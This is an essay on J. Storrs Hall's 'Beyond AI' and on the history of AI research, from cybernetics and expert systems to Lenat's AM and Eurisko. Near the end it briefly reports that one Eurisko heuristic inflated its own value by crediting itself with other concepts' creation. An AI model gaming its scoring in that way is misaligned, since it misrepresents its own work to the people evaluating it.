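# J. Storrs Hall on the history of AI research and the failure of hand-built intelligence in "Beyond AI"

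## The book and the research it looks back on

*Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* is a popular book by the American computer scientist J. Storrs Hall about the past and future of artificial intelligence (AI). Prometheus Books published it in May 2007. In several chapters, Hall tells the history of attempts to build thinking machines, because he wanted to know why so much clever work had not produced a general intelligence. In *Self-improving AI*, a journal paper based on the book's seventh chapter, Hall (2007) wrote that after half a century of programming intelligence more or less directly, AI researchers were close to building a mind that lacked only "the key abilities of being able to learn and grow".

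Hall came to the subject from computer hardware. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a mathematics degree from Drew University in 1976, then work at Rutgers University from 1977 to 1997 as a research assistant, systems programmer and computer systems architect. He earned his doctorate there in 1994 with a thesis on associative processing, which means computing with memory that finds data by content. Such a memory compares a pattern with every stored item at once and flags the matches, while ordinary memory returns whatever is stored at a numbered address. Hall published the first parallel version of a standard shortest-path algorithm for associative machines, and he remarks that the analysis in his dissertation "may have contributed to the collapse of the field".

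The AI research he lists is mostly about automated design, including a program that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they had to carry out. Readers of popular science knew him better for nanotechnology, especially for "utility fog", an imagined material made of swarms of tiny robots. In July 2006 he gave a paper on self-improving AI at AI@50, Dartmouth College's conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that most histories treat as the start of the field. It became chapter 7 of the book. The publisher credits Hall with a thirty-year career in AI and computer science, which is fair if that means mainly computer science. He worked in a computer science department through the rise and fall that he describes, but his publication list does not connect him with any of the famous AI systems of the period.

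Simon & Schuster's page for the book trade describes the 410-page *Beyond AI* as a "layperson's guide". The bookseller TextbookRush lists the book's 21 chapters with all their sub-headings. Four chapters cover the history of AI research. "Cybernetics" includes sections on "The Strange Death of Cybernetics" and "What We Lost". "Symbolic AI: The Golden Age" covers the early chatbot ELIZA, the programming language LISP and Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO, which searched for new concepts by themselves. "Diaspora" is Hall's word for the dispersal of AI researchers from general intelligence into near-term applications. "The New Synthesis" covers evolutionary psychology and the computational theory of mind, and ends with a section called "Renaissance". Hall diagnoses the failure of hand-built intelligence in "Autogeny", his word for a system's ability to extend and improve itself. Later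 chapters contain his own design for a mind, his forecasts and a long treatment of machine ethics.

Reviewers valued the history more as a summary than as original research. Peter (2007), in *Beyond AI*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, found the first two thirds of the book more eloquent than its competitors but otherwise no better. The review saved its strongest praise for the last five chapters, on philosophy and ethics. A reviewer on LibraryThing's *Beyond AI* page liked the historical part so much that he thought the book could have been called "Before AI".

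Hall covered some of the same material elsewhere. The section titles of *Self-improving AI* match the sub-headings of chapter 7, "Beyond Human Ken?", almost one for one, so the paper is a close guide to that chapter's argument. The Foresight Institute's short post *A brief history of AI* gives his explanation of why AI floundered in the 1980s. Hall was president of the institute, a nanotechnology organisation, in 2009 and 2010.

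### Symbolic AI and expert systems

For much of the period Hall looks back on, "AI" meant symbolic AI, in which people write symbols for things in the world and rules for manipulating them, and a program applies the rules. For example, a garage might want a program that diagnoses cars that will not start, and a mechanic might supply three rules.

1. IF the engine does not turn over AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is flat.
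2. IF the engine does not turn over AND the headlights are bright, THEN the starter motor has failed.
3. IF the battery is flat, THEN connect jump leads.

A driver types in that the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim. Both conditions of rule 1 hold, so the program adds "the battery is flat" to its list of facts. This new fact satisfies rule 3, so the program prints the advice to connect jump leads. A strength of this approach is that anyone who doubts the advice can trace the steps that led to it.

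Another car comes in with a failed starter motor and headlights that look dim because mud covers them. The driver types in the same two facts, and the program prints the same advice, which is useless. A mechanic would have wiped the glass. The program has no symbol for mud and no rule connecting mud with light, so it cannot detect the mistake. The mechanic can add a fourth rule about dirty headlights, and the program will then handle this case but fail on the next one that nobody thought of.

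Researchers could avoid such cases by limiting a program to a small, simple world. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for a 1971 thesis, answered typed English questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. It worked out what pronouns referred to, pointed out ambiguities and answered questions about its own actions. Hall gives the program its own section in his "Golden Age" chapter, and students of AI read extracts from its dialogue for decades. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh reports that Winograd later said the dialogue followed a careful script and the program had never worked robustly, even in its world of blocks.

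Expert systems were the commercial form of symbolic AI. An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules taken from specialists to one narrow field, and the garage program is a toy version of one. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford pioneered them with Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data, and then Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. Haigh describes how "knowledge engineers" interviewed the experts, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When an answer was wrong, they traced the rules that had led to it and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could perform as well as a skilled professional.

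XCON seemed to bear him out. It started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for VAX computers, made by DEC, into factory configurations. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems.

Symbolic AI is nicknamed GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI". The philosopher John Haugeland coined the term in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* for a branch of cognitive science based on the theory that thought is computation. He excluded expert systems because their makers did not claim to be applying psychology. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disputed both points in a draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987). He argued that AI needed only the weaker claim that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour, however human brains produce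 it, and that expert systems represented the current state of the science. Later writers have mostly used the term more broadly, for symbolic AI in general. Hall uses it in the Foresight post for the AI that took over from cybernetics.

### Cybernetics and machines that learn from examples

Cybernetics, which began in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, which changes the next measurement. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field, but its boundaries were never clear. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ronald Kline's history of the subject, describes cybernetics as, among other things, a field of study, a worldview, a buzzword, a fad and a theory of automation,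 all at once.

Connectionism grew up in the same surroundings. It is AI built from networks of simple neuron-like units whose connection strengths are learned. (In Hall's table of contents the only heading that mentions neural networks stands in the cybernetics chapter, under "The Remains of Cybernetics".) Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron is the simplest case. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if not. During training, a procedure compares the output $y$ with the right answer $t$ and adjusts every weight:

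$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + (t - y)\,x_i$$

A correct output leaves the weights alone. A wrong one shifts the weights of whichever inputs were on.

The garage can use this too. For cars whose engines do not turn over, the perceptron has to decide whether the battery is flat. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the headlights are dim, and $x_2$ is 1 if they are muddy. The threshold and both weights start at 0. The first car has dim, clean headlights and a flat battery, so the right answer is 1. The total is 0, so the output is 0, and the correction raises $w_1$ to 1. The second car has dim, muddy headlights and a good battery, so the right answer is 0. The total is now 1, so the output is 1, and the correction lowers both weights by 1, to 0 and −1. When the first car is presented again, the output is wrongly 0, and $w_1$ returns to 1. With weights of 1 and −1, the perceptron classifies both cars correctly.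 Nobody wrote a rule about mud, but somebody did decide to record it, and without that second input the perceptron could not have learned to distinguish the two cars, however long it trained.

Some early AI programs also did this restricted kind of learning. McCarthy's review describes Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which replayed master games and adjusted the weights it gave to features such as the number of kings and control of the centre. The program could not learn a stratagem in which one king pins two opposing men against the edge of the board, because the disaster might come 30 moves later and the stratagem did not fit readily into a weighted sum of features. Human players learn such things as they play. McCarthy thought it should be easier to build a program that a person could tell about the stratagem without knowing how the code worked. He compared anything else to "education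 by brain surgery".

A single perceptron also cannot output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise, whatever its weights. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold while their sum did not, which is possible only if the threshold is negative. But with a negative threshold, the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are off. Networks with several layers can do this task. Training them requires a method for working out how much each weight in the inner layers contributed to an error, and the best known is backpropagation.

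### From Dartmouth to the AI winter

Historians argue about why AI rose and fell when it did, but the main events are not in dispute.

- 1956: McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon held a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, written the year before, set out seven aspects of the problem. The fifth, as Hall points out, was self-improvement.
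- Late 1950s: Rosenblatt developed the perceptron with money from the US Navy, and predicted that it might one day make decisions and translate languages.
- 1969: Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, on what such machines could and could not compute. Mainstream perceptron research stopped abruptly, according to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, and connectionists had trouble finding major funding until the 1980s.
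- 1973: The mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI to Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill supported industrial automation and the study of the brain, but opposed paying for a science of machine intelligence that would unite them.
- Early 1980s: Expert-system companies multiplied, and Japan's Fifth Generation computing project alarmed Western governments into spending. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving military vehicle as a test case.
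- Mid-1980s: Research on neural networks revived.
- Late 1980s: The expert-systems boom collapsed. DARPA gave up its flagship vehicle project at the end of 1987.

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. The phrase is older than the slump it now describes. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel at the main American AI conference in 1984, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. He spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. He also described a worst case, which he thought unlikely, in which every startup failed, funding ended and everybody hurriedly renamed their projects. Some people already called this the AI winter, by analogy with nuclear winter.

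Many accounts add an earlier winter, from 1974 to 1980, and trace it to Lighthill. Haigh argues that it did not happen in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, rose from 1,241 when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. This is good evidence that the community was growing, but little evidence of how much money reached MIT or Stanford, and Haigh allows that researchers at the most visible laboratories may well have suffered. A history that follows those laboratories can therefore describe a winter in the 1970s without being wrong, as long as it does not treat them as the whole field.

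The revival of neural networks took place largely outside anything called AI. Patrick Winston never mentioned connectionism in his textbook, the most widely adopted of the 1970s, and Elaine Rich dismissed it in two sentences in hers, published in 1983. Researchers therefore worked on networks under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and did not bring AI back into fashion until the 2010s. Hall's book came out before then, in 2007, and his publisher advertised "renewed optimism" that human-level intelligence was within reach. Yet by Haigh's count of a large collection of English texts, mentions of artificial intelligence in 2010 were at less than a third of their 1980s peak and still falling.

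## Hall's explanation of why AI research stalled

Hall explains the stall in two paragraphs of *A brief history of AI*, a Foresight Institute post for people who ask why AI researchers still have no AI to show after so long. In his account, cybernetics was the original attempt to understand the brain and build smart machines, and its insights became the basis of control theory and neuroscience. The field broke up because its leaders quarrelled and because Wiener's antiauthoritarian stances brought it political disfavour in the United States. Symbolic AI therefore began with "a built-in bias" against some of the insights of cybernetics. In the 1980s, AI researchers also turned from basic research to applications too early. Robotics work in the 1990s then forced them to take up control theory and neuroscience, and Hall considers the bias repaired.

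Two more of his posts, the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* and *AGI Roadmap meeting*, give more detail on the turn to applications. Not all of this should be attributed to *Beyond AI*. The headings of the book's cybernetics chapter fit the post, but under "Diaspora", TextbookRush lists "Computing Power", "Common LISP", "Formalist Float", "Fuzzy Language", "Symbol Grounding" and "Competence", none of which obviously concerns funding. A reader's review on LibraryThing attributes the stall in the book to "a fixation on coding everything". In the posts, Hall does not discuss Dartmouth, perceptrons, the Lighthill report or the neural-network revival of the 1980s, and he mentions neither expert systems nor an AI winter by name, so using the posts to credit him with an opinion on any of them would be a guess.

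### The break-up of cybernetics

Feedback is presumably the main insight that AI lost. Hall does not list the lost insights, but he ends the post by arguing that a future AI will need feedback in "the basic fabric of its computing platform". Suppose a robot has to roll 10 metres to a door, but its wheels slip, so each move covers only 90% of the distance ordered. If it plans the whole move in advance, it orders 10 metres and stops after 9. With feedback, it measures the remaining gap after each move and orders another move of that length. The gap shrinks to 1 metre, then to 10 centimetres, and after $n$ moves it is $10 \times 0.1^n$ metres, so the robot gets to the door even though its programmer knew nothing about the slipping.

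Engineers understood this well before Wiener wrote about it. As Haigh (2003) explains in a review of David Mindell's history *Between Human and Machine*, the Sperry Gyroscope company had built semi-automatic controls for ships, planes and anti-aircraft guns, and Bell Labs had developed a theory of feedback for telephone amplifiers. Wartime projects at MIT combined this work. Wiener's design for predicting the path of enemy aircraft was too complicated to use during the war, and the government committee that funded it ended the project in favour of simpler designs that worked equally well. Hall therefore gives cybernetics too much credit when he calls it the basis of control theory. This matters for his story because control engineers apparently kept using their own versions of the ideas whatever happened to cybernetics, and AI researchers could have learned about feedback from nearby electrical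 engineers.

Wiener quarrelled with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who together had described neurons as logical switches. Hall calls the quarrel "a veritable soap opera". Brown (2006) tells the story in a Physics Today review of *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's biography of Wiener. Wiener's wife, Margaret, hated McCulloch for his drinking, his politics and his freewheeling life. In 1951 she told Wiener that young men in McCulloch's group had taken advantage of their daughter years before. Jerry Lettvin, one of the biographers' informants, suggested that this was a lie. Wiener immediately cut off McCulloch and the whole group, who then gave up developing his ideas. The biographers argue that this ended cybernetics as a unified field.

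The quarrel certainly devastated a research group, but the damage to the field is harder to establish. The Macy conferences, at which cyberneticists argued about brains and machines, continued until 1953, two years after the quarrel. The American Society for Cybernetics, in its account of these meetings, finds little evidence that even the regulars were consciously working toward a new field, so there may have been less to break up than Hall supposes. British cyberneticists were also building simple learning machines, and a family quarrel in Massachusetts does not explain what became of them. The dates fit badly too, because the word counts that Haigh gives in Communications of the ACM show that discussion of cybernetics fell sharply during the 1970s, some twenty years after the quarrel.

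Haigh's review of Mindell contains a less dramatic explanation. He argues that cybernetics worked largely as metaphor outside engineering, and that historians might do better to treat it as an intellectual marketing tool. If he is right, people in many disciplines took the parts they could use and eventually dropped the name. A historian could test this by comparing McCulloch's circle with cybernetic groups that had no part in the quarrel. If they all drifted into other disciplines at about the same time, the quarrel made little difference.

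The political part of Hall's explanation has much less evidence behind it. KubeDojo's *The Cybernetics Movement* records that Wiener himself withdrew from classified weapons work after Hiroshima. His refusal could have cost cybernetics a good deal of funding, since military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s. But Hall's word is "disfavor", which implies that funders were unwilling, not that Wiener didn't apply. A rejected grant application, or an official's memo giving Wiener's politics as a reason to keep away, would be better evidence. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays on AI by philosophers and sociologists, McCarthy recommended looking for documents of this kind. He noted that historians of AI could use the Freedom of Information Act to find out what officials had thought they were paying for.

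### AI's bias against cybernetics

In the same review, McCarthy more or less confesses to the bias that Hall describes. One of his reasons for inventing the term "artificial intelligence", he wrote, was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought its concentration on analog feedback misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. Minsky told McCarthy that he had known both Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann and that neither had influenced him, because he disagreed with their ideas. (Minsky did acknowledge McCulloch and Pitts.)

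This is strong evidence that the bias existed, even though McCarthy was writing more than thirty years later, but it is poor evidence for Hall's explanation of the bias. Hall argues that AI developed without the insights of cybernetics because cybernetics had collapsed, but nobody needs to escape association with a field that has already collapsed. McCarthy was keeping his distance from Wiener, a famous man whose approach he thought wrong, and he had an alternative. According to his review, the Dartmouth meeting gave the first public emphasis to the idea that the key to AI was programming computers rather than building special machines, and neither Wiener nor McCulloch thought in those terms. The founders of AI would probably have gone their own way even if Wiener and McCulloch had remained close friends.

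AI was also less biased at the start than Hall suggests. The Dartmouth proposal listed "neuron nets" as a topic, and McCarthy invited Minsky because of his early work on them. Haigh argues in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that AI's leaders drew firm boundaries against cybernetic approaches during the 1960s, as AI settled into the new computer science departments. He cites an analysis of citations in which connectionist work was more prominent than symbolic work until the early 1960s and much less prominent in the 1970s and 1980s. Allen Newell, whose symbolic approach prevailed, remembered that researchers on "continuous" systems ended up in electrical engineering. The separation therefore took about a decade, and university departments played a large part in it.

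Money was also a factor. The Open University's *Conclusion* to its unit on symbolic AI and cybernetics quotes Papert's admission that he wrote *Perceptrons* partly because he saw funding and research energy being "dissipated" on connectionist applications. Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert site, that people read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown only that single-layer networks had serious limitations. He also conceded that the book misleadingly suggested such networks were the heart of connectionism. A historian could use this evidence to strengthen Hall's case by explaining the bias partly as a fight over grants, without relying on Wiener's family troubles.

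It is unclear how much the bias held AI back. The Open University text reports that many theorists now consider symbolic AI's neglect of the body and of activity its greatest mistake. This is easy to believe for robots, but it is harder to see how a control loop would have helped XCON, which had no body to move and whose problem was the upkeep of its rules. Hall's explanation covers such programs only if "feedback" includes learning from one's mistakes, which is much harder to build than the feedback control engineers understood.

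### The diaspora

In *Nanotech and AI*, Hall compares AI with nanotechnology, his other field. Both began with a clear and powerful vision. As they grew, he writes, funding "attracted many people whose goals had more to do with getting money" than with pursuing the vision, and a diaspora followed in both fields. In *AGI Roadmap meeting*, he adds that AI's diaspora happened longer ago and may have been deeper. He credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with coining "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to separate McCarthy and Minsky's original goal from the "mundane, incremental work" called AI. Hall had done some of that work himself. His microprocessor-design program was part of a big AI project at Rutgers, but people were already beginning to call such programs design automation.

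There is plenty of support for his picture of the 1980s. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by 1984 the main American AI conference was starting to feel like a trade show, and anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could get a lucrative job. One veteran recalled new companies appearing at what seemed like one a week. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware. This is very close to Hall's "before it was really ready". (Hall writes that AI "floundered" in the 1980s. He presumably means its progress toward general intelligence, since attendance at AI conferences did not peak until 1986.)

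The historical record gives less support to the idea that money drew researchers away from general intelligence, because most of them had already stopped talking about it. Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed the history of AI forecasts and found that few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, in part because earlier optimism had embarrassed the field. In 1973, Congress also barred ARPA, as DARPA was then called, from funding work without a direct connection to military needs. Expert systems became a business several years later. General methods may well have failed first, after which researchers settled for narrow ones and investors arrived once there were narrow products to sell.

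McCarthy suggested studying such shifts by classifying and counting doctoral theses and papers from the main international AI conference. If work on general intelligence had already dwindled by 1980, money cannot have been the main cause. Hall's explanation would be much more plausible if the decline came in the following years, as many newcomers with other interests entered the field.

The people who led AI into business came from within the field. Feigenbaum was a student of Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, and had worked on expert systems since the 1960s. He later co-founded three companies. Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) describes how Feigenbaum praised Japan's Fifth Generation project at its launch in Tokyo in 1981, then came home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. The project was basic research with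 no commercial products planned, but the alarm helped bring about the billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative, which in turn inspired a five-year, $1.5 billion European programme.

Cyc is an awkward case for Hall's explanation. It was the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s, and its leader, Douglas Lenat, did not give up on general intelligence. He wanted to enter enough everyday knowledge by hand for the program to learn the rest by reading, a task estimated at 2,000 person-years. An industrial consortium paid for the project for about a decade. By 2017 Cyc had 24.5 million rules and was "nowhere near achieving general intelligence", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. One project cannot settle the matter, but if distraction had been the main problem, one would expect Cyc to have made more progress.

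Early commercialisation does not have to ruin a field. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also went from bold idea to university prototype to startup, and which produced Oracle. Buyers of expert systems found that software meant to automate expertise required them to hire new experts to maintain it. IEEE Spectrum attributes the crash to specialised hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers. Both explanations are about the product, so they fit Hall's complaint that AI was not ready but do not support his complaint about people's motives.

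Garvey's own explanation of the booms and busts is that AI researchers made promises they could not keep. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers who had promised ARPA too much felt they could not promise less in their next proposal, "so they promised more". Eventually ARPA cut some of their contracts to almost nothing. In Garvey's account the trouble started with the founders and how they raised money, whereas Hall argues that the founders' vision lost out to people who came later. Moravec's recollection supports Garvey's explanation, at least for the 1970s.

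Garvey also warns that AI insiders have written most of the histories of AI. Hall is an insider, and his post is openly a defence of the field. He puts most of the blame on feuds, politics and fortune-hunters, which is convenient for that defence. This is a reason to prefer counts and archives to anyone's memories, including Moravec's, though it doesn't prove Hall wrong.

### The repair of the 1990s

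Hall dates the repair to the time when "AI robotics began to get serious". Haigh's column *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) gives him a good deal of support. Shakey, a robot of the 1960s, built a model of its surroundings from sensor readings, planned a course of action inside the model and then tried to carry it out. Rodney Brooks of MIT thought this was backwards. Insects move about fluently with tiny brains, so he argued that robots should get their intelligent behaviour from constant interaction with the world. By the early 2000s, millions of robotic vacuum cleaners from the company he and his students founded were following walls and crossing floors. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of 1995 counted even a thermostat as an agent, though of the lowest class. Brooks also shared Hall's view of the diaspora, complaining in 1991 of "a retreat into specialized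 subproblems".

The book seems to describe the recovery differently. Its chapter "The New Synthesis" is about evolutionary psychology, and the headings don't include robots or control theory. Hall was cheerful about the result. A LibraryThing reader paraphrases page 240 as an announcement that the good ship Artificial Intelligence has all hands on deck and clear sailing ahead.

Much of what changed AI in the 1990s came from outside robotics. Judea Pearl's networks for reasoning with probabilities, which he set out in a 1988 book, gave researchers an alternative to rules that were either true or false. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group had been working on speech recognition since the 1970s without trying to write down what linguists knew. Their program used a huge collection of text to estimate how often one word follows another. When a sound might be "court" or "caught", such a program can choose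 "court" after "supreme" because that pair is far more common. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language processing.

Neural networks descended from cybernetics, so Hall can fairly count their return as a recovery of something lost. Their first high-profile success was reading handwritten digits. Bell Labs began that work in the mid-1980s with data from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. By 1996, Bell Labs' networks were in commercial cheque-reading machines.

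Both projects had near-term commercial aims. IBM wanted a new market for its mainframes and did not think of its speech research as AI. On Hall's account, this sort of work "did little to advance the central vision". He qualified this in *Nanotech and AI*, where he wrote that nobody could yet tell which sidetracks were dead ends and which were "essential detours around roadblocks".

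## What Hall thought hand-built AI lacked

Feuds, politics and premature business might explain why AI progressed slowly, but they leave open what researchers should have been building. Hall takes up this question in *Self-improving AI*, starting from a sum that Alan Turing did in 1950. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, he thought, about 60 people might write an intelligent program in 50 years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". If they worked every day of the year, they would produce

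$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \text{ billion digits}$$

Hall suspects that a mind needs more than a billion bits. But programmers now have better tools, so he considers 3,000 programmer-years a reasonable guess at the work required.

Turing wanted to save time by programming the mind of a child and then educating it. Hall reckons that the education would take some fraction of an adult's time for 20 years. Even a full-time tutor would spend only 20 person-years, or 0.67% of the 3,000. The comparison leaves out the work of writing the child program, which nobody knew how to do. Turing hoped the program would be short because he pictured a child's brain as a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Hall calls that "quite optimistic".

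Hall's other argument doesn't depend on the length of the child program. Adults can still learn, draw inferences and form new concepts, so anyone who writes an adult mind by hand has to write those abilities too. They might as well write them first and let the machine learn the rest. This assumes that the abilities work in a mind that knows very little, and Lenat bet on the opposite with Cyc. According to Hall, Turing's slow route was standard practice in AI for half a century, and it came close to producing a mind that could do everything except learn and grow.

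### Formalist float and autogeny

In "Beyond AI", Hall calls one of the problems with writing a mind by hand "formalist float". A reader who reviewed the book on LibraryThing in 2010 describes this as the general problem of codifying the complexities of reality, though Hall may define the term more narrowly. The muddy headlights in the garage are presumably an example, since "the headlights are dim" leaves out why they are dim.

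The same reader links formalist float to autogeny, though notes that Hall does not explicitly do so. The reader argues that code is a "frozen snapshot", so float is a problem only if the code cannot keep developing. Suppose the garage begins to repair electric cars. "The engine does not turn over" is now true of every electric car, even one with only a flat tyre. The mechanic can write more rules, and the perceptron can adjust its weights, but neither program can add "electric" to the things it tracks. A program with autogeny could extend its own vocabulary and then learn using the new terms.

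Another LibraryThing reader says Hall was complaining about systems that worked in closed environments with fixed rules, such as chess, but failed in unpredictable ones. According to this reader, Hall would still build some basic abilities into a robot by hand and let it develop from there.

### Fifty years of trying

Hall doesn't accuse AI researchers of ignoring Turing's advice. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop wrote that some schemes for self-improvement already existed and deserved further study. In 1958 McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people would improve by telling it things. It inspired much work on planning and knowledge representation, but it never showed the general learning ability that McCarthy had wanted from it. McCarthy warned that people might not realise how far the field was from programs that learned from experience as well as humans do.

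Other researchers tried to build a complete architecture for a mind, from GPS, Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, to the later system Soar. Hall concluded that none of these systems could learn as people do. He found that programs that learned from experience, such as Samuel's checkers player, could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, while general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Hall gives no test results for Soar, though, and its developers were still working on it. The list of papers for AGI-08, a conference on general intelligence held the year after the book came out, includes one by John Laird on extending Soar.

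A program could also extend itself by writing more code. Automatic programming was a strong subfield of AI until about 1980 and then largely disappeared. Hall repeats Lou Steinberg's explanation that a specification is useful only if it is much simpler than the program, but understanding such a specification takes arbitrary knowledge of the world. A human programmer told to "send reminders to customers who are late paying" knows not to send one to a customer who died last week.

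Lenat started in automatic programming, and his first big program illustrates Hall's divide. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how Lenat imagined a roomful of experts writing a program together, scripted their conversation, and wrote about a hundred subroutines to play the experts. The subroutines perfectly reproduced a well-known program from Winston's doctoral thesis, but they could do nothing else because Lenat had given each one only the few facts that the script required. He decided that his next program should not work toward a predetermined result.

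### How AM worked

That program was AM, the Automated Mathematician, which earned Lenat his doctorate in 1976. By Johnson's count, it began with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to generalize any concept that had few examples. AM kept a list of possible tasks, worked on the most promising one, and added any new concepts and tasks that resulted. In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat (1977) reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour.

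Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructed the route from sets to number theory after partly rebuilding AM and its successor at MIT.

1. Lenat had supplied a test for whether two lists are equal. AM loosened it into a test for whether they have the same length.
2. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a way to turn any two lists of the same length into equal lists. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so that (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both became (T, T, T).
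3. AM restricted its existing operations to these rows of Ts, which gave it arithmetic. For example, joining two Ts to three Ts makes five.
4. From multiplication AM got to divisors, and then to the numbers with exactly two of them, which are the primes. (Haase and Johnson credit different heuristics with this step.)
5. It restricted addition to primes, compared the sums with the even numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

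Lenat, not AM, named the rows of Ts "Numbers", and Haase argues that this supplied much of their meaning. Lenat made a similar concession himself. AM started with the notion of a bag, a collection that can contain the same thing twice. Bags are such a natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic that Lenat attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic.

AM did so well because of how it stored its concepts. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO*, each definition was a short piece of LISP code that tested whether something was an example. The test for a "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that each of its elements was too. To generalize this concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout and get a test for lists of lists, a sensible concept. AM did not understand what it was editing, but LISP has its roots in mathematics, so useful mathematical ideas are short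 in LISP, and a small change to one often produces another.

### Why AM ran out of steam

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts dropped from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat's explanation is that the definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, and a small blind change to code that long rarely produces anything useful.

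Haase found a different fault, compatible with Lenat's. A discovery program has to be able to make further discoveries from its own results. CANONIZE took AM from sets to numbers but could do nothing more with what it had produced. It recognised only a few simple relations between lists, such as adding or reordering elements, and the rows of Ts it produced had no structure for it to work on.

A program that does reuse its results soon has too many. Combining AM's 115 starting concepts in pairs, in just one way, would have produced $115^2 = 13{,}225$ candidates, and pairing those would have produced about 175 million. AM therefore needed good heuristics to choose among them, and the ones Lenat had written were for sets.

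### Eurisko

Lenat's remedy was to treat heuristics as concepts, so that a program could improve them with the same methods it used on other concepts. He began this program, Eurisko, in 1976. "Time after time, the results were terrible," he wrote. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some of them over a page long, so they were even less suited to small changes than AM's late definitions. Over the next six years, Lenat and his colleagues broke these parts up into many specialised slots. For instance, many heuristics finished by printing something, so the team made a slot for final printing and moved those commands into it. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to produce useful heuristics.

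Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, and Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and adjusted its ratings. It lowered the value of energy guns from 500 to 100, for example, because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. After some 10,000 battles, Eurisko settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, while most human players brought about 20 lightly armoured ones. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a new one won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat weeded out mistakes each morning and gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

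Eurisko could also change its own rules, with mixed results. One heuristic rose steadily in value without doing anything useful, because it looked for the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator. Another marked all machine-made heuristics as bad, and as a result was among the first that Eurisko deleted. Lenat had stored the program's control code in a form that Eurisko could modify, but its changes always introduced bugs.

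Hall writes that AM and Eurisko "came the closest to exhibiting the kind of learning that was desired", and that Lenat's famous analysis explains why both stopped making progress. The evidence for this is much stronger for AM than for Eurisko. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown attribute AM's limits to its inability to find new heuristics, but report that work on this problem had just begun to succeed. Still, people did most of the redesigning of Eurisko's language, and Lenat expected the program to get stuck unless its set of slots kept growing. This supports Hall's view that the missing ability was autogeny.

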